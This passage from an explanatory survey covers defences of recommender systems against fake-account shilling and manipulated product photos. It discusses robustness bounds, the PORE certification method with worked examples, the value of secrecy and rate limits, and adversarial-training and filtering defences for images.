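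Like the influence limit, this is a guarantee about an average. Yan and Van Roy warn that it doesn't show whether an attack has significantly changed the predictions for a particular product. The inequality does give a weaker limit for one product, however. Multiplying $D^2$ by $h$ gives the total squared distortion, which can't exceed $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{1-f}$ however many products Alice rates, so no single product can account for more than that. Here are the limits, converted to stars on a five-point scale:

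| Fake share of all accounts | Average over 10 products | Average over 40 products | One product alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.37 | 2.35 |

With 47 fake accounts beside 943 genuine ones, the limit on the shift in one product's predicted ratings is 0.62 stars. The average attack that Williams tested at that size moved predictions by 1.7 stars in a user-based system. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the limit is an average over all the model's expected users, and fans of one genre could see a larger shift. The gap still suggests that the choice of algorithm can greatly reduce the effect of each fake account.

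Nearest-neighbour methods have no such bound. Yan and Van Roy prove this with an example in which all genuine users agree about every product but leave some unrated. Half the accounts are fake, and each one copies a genuine profile and fills the gaps with the opposite ratings. However many products a user rates, for half of the remaining predictions a third of the user's nearest neighbours are fakes with the wrong answer, so the system predicts 2/3 where it should predict 1. The average distortion stays at 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale. A linear method with the same share of fakes is guaranteed to do better once the user has rated seven products.

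Yan and Van Roy also tested real data, with 4,000 Netflix users, 500 films and fake accounts that made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. Each fake user gave top ratings to half the films. Two methods with the robust property, one exactly linear and one that becomes linear as the data grows, stayed within the bound, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it. All three were less accurate than Netflix's own system, but the researchers had not tuned them for accuracy. The test is weak evidence about the usual attack, because a seller would normally promote one film, not 250.

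### Certifying part of a recommendation list

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies how many of a user's top $N$ recommendations would survive any attack with a given number of fake users. A guarantee about average error, by contrast, doesn't show whether a particular customer's list can be trusted.

PORE trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and combines their recommendations by vote. With 943 genuine users, one fake user and samples of 200, about 79% of samples contain no fake user, so the recommenders trained on them are unaffected. With nine fake users, a 1% share, 12% of samples contain none.

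The certificate compares the votes for an item with the votes an attacker could add. Suppose each small recommender casts one vote per user. Alice is in 200 of every 943 samples, so the items nominated for her share votes from 21.2% of all possible samples. When the attacker adds $e$ fake users to $n$ genuine ones, new samples of size $s$ become possible that contain both Alice and a fake. As a proportion of the original samples, their number is

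$$\sigma=\frac{\binom{n+e-1}{s-1}-\binom{n-1}{s-1}}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

PORE assumes the worst, that the attacker controls every vote from these new samples. To leave fewer than $r$ of Alice's ten items on her list, the attacker has to lift at least $11-r$ outside items above her $r$-th strongest item, and these have to share the new votes. If every outside item already has a vote share of at most $q$, at least $r$ of the ten are safe when

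$$p_r>q+\frac{\sigma}{11-r}$$

where $p_r$ is the vote share of the $r$-th strongest item.

Take invented shares of 7%, 4.5%, 2.5%, 1.5%, 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.3% for Alice's ten films, and 0.1% for any other film. One fake user gives $\sigma=5.7\%$. The fifth film needs more than $0.1+5.7/6=1.05\%$ and has 1.2%. The sixth needs more than $0.1+5.7/5=1.24\%$ and has 0.9%. At least five of the ten films will therefore stay on Alice's list whatever the fake user does. More fake users weaken the certificate quickly:

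| Fake users | New votes ($\sigma$) | Films certain to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5 |
| 2 | 12.9% | 3 |
| 3 | 21.9% | 2 |
| 5 | 48.0% | 1 |
| 7 | 89.6% | 0 |

There is also a limit on how much protection any user can get. Even if every vote for Alice went to one film, giving it 21.2%, that film would be safe from at most ten fake users at these settings. That is about 1% of the number of genuine users, which is the standard attack budget in recent papers.

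The protection sacrifices little accuracy. With the best-known item-based method, 33.3% of PORE's top-ten recommendations on this dataset were films the user had actually rated, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. On MovieLens-1M the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. With BPR, PORE did better than the ordinary version on both datasets. But these comparisons used larger samples than the default for certificates. On the small dataset they used 300 users instead of 200, which by the same calculation lowers the limit from ten fake users to six. Jia and colleagues say the sample size controls this trade-off, because smaller samples protect against more fake users but eventually make recommendations worse. To produce certificates, the site also has to train up to 100,000 small recommenders, but far fewer are enough for recommendations alone.

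PORE's guarantee assumes that the attacker knows all the ratings and the algorithm, so learning about the defence doesn't help them. It also assumes that each fake user may rate the entire catalogue, so it holds up to a given number of fake accounts, however many items each one rates. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting how many items an account can rate would allow stronger guarantees.

The certificate offers little protection, however, against a seller's push attack. The target needs only one place on Alice's list, so a certificate would have to cover all ten of her films to keep it out. With these settings, PORE can certify at most eight of the ten, even against a single fake user. One fake account might still fail, but the certificate can't rule out its success. Jia and colleagues leave a guarantee against promotion for future work. The calculation also has to start from clean ratings,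 which a site that has already been attacked may not have.

### What secrecy and limits are worth

Hiding information seems to hinder attackers less than one might expect. Cohen and colleagues' visual attacks were only slightly less effective when the attacker saw ranks instead of scores, though usually much less effective when the attacker saw only the top of the ranking. Rounding view counts weakened Yang and colleagues' simulated attacks by about 40% and may be a better tradeoff, since few visitors would mind it.

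By *Reverse Attack*'s figures, keeping both the model and the ratings secret would at most roughly double what an attacker spends on accounts. Counting purchases instead of clicks raises the attacker's costs far more, but Yan and Van Roy point out that page views, though probably less honest than purchases, are far more plentiful and can improve recommendations if the site uses them properly. They also expect that asking every user for a credit card number would drive people away from free services such as YouTube.

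Their suggestion that new users should rate about 21 products first would also mean more ratings for attackers who open accounts to read recommendations. Cohen and colleagues' attack on the general population uses 200 accounts with one item each, and under this rule those accounts would need about 4,200 ratings. The 100,000 accounts that *Reverse Attack* may need for sampling would need about 2.1 million. The rule would make getting started tedious for genuine newcomers, and some would surely leave.

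Limits on requests mainly slow the attacker down. Collecting 100,000 product pages takes 17 days at four requests a minute and 69 days at one. Such limits wouldn't stop *AlignPoison*, which needed only about 100 queries on one dataset. *AlignPoison* would need more resources if the recommender accepted only the histories of real accounts, because the attacker could no longer make up a history for each query.

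Limiting how often sellers can change an item's photo looks like one of the least burdensome defences, since most sellers would probably never notice. At one change a week, the 640 uploads per item in Cohen and colleagues' main experiment would take over 12 years, and even their version with 240 uploads would take more than four and a half. The limit does nothing against attacks that need a single upload, but outsiders gained much less from those than from the attacks that use feedback.

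### Defending the photo itself

Adversarial training is the best-known defence for image-based recommenders. The site makes small harmful changes to its own training examples and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. One alters the feature vector that the image network produces and trains the recommender to tolerate the change. The other alters the photos and retrains the image network.

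Anelli and colleagues' 2020 study found that retraining the network was ineffective at protecting visual recommenders. One likely reason is that retraining teaches the network to keep recognising socks as socks, but the recommender uses the whole feature vector, so a photo can move up the ranking without changing category. A later study by the same group tested adversarial training against three kinds of image manipulation. It measured how many of the attacked category's items appeared in people's top recommendations, which is closer to what a seller wants than the network's error rate.

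Robust training can also make recommendations worse for everybody, because the model becomes somewhat less sensitive to real differences between photos. Merra examines both this loss of quality and whether the training makes recommendations more biased.

Yin and colleagues instead put a filter in front of the recommender, so that the site doesn't have to retrain it. One network tries to reconstruct the original photo from the altered one. It uses a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of a picture to each other, because the attacks consist of many small local changes. A second network learns to tell altered photos from clean ones. The researchers train the two together, so that reconstructed photos move closer to clean ones and further from altered ones.

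The tests of the filter used VBPR and two Amazon fashion datasets. They covered two standard attacks, one that changes every colour value once and one that repeats smaller changes over several steps, as Cohen and colleagues' white-box attack does. The filter protected the recommender against both attacks better than existing defences did, and the second network detected altered photos with high accuracy. Both attacks were meant to make the recommendations worse in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about a seller who wants to push one product. The tests also don't show how the filter would do against an attacker who knows about it and chooses changes that survive the reconstruction.

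Jia and colleagues describe the same problem for shilling, where each new defence works against existing attacks until somebody designs an attack for it. They wanted a guarantee for that reason. None of these studies offers a certificate like PORE's for the photo defences.

Platforms' routine compression and rescaling of images may already be a simple defence against invisible changes, since they defeated the pixel attack in Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests. They don't stop visible edits such as stickers and crops. Creators can make those easily, but moderators and customers can see them, and a cover that looks misleading may lose the clicks that the higher ranking was meant to bring.

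Attackers who change the photo and the text together are harder to defend against, because cleaning the photo leaves the altered description in place. *Band Together*, also from 2026, trains a recommender on such coordinated attacks. Writing a new description costs a seller almost nothing, so a defence that covers only photos may lead attackers to change the text instead.
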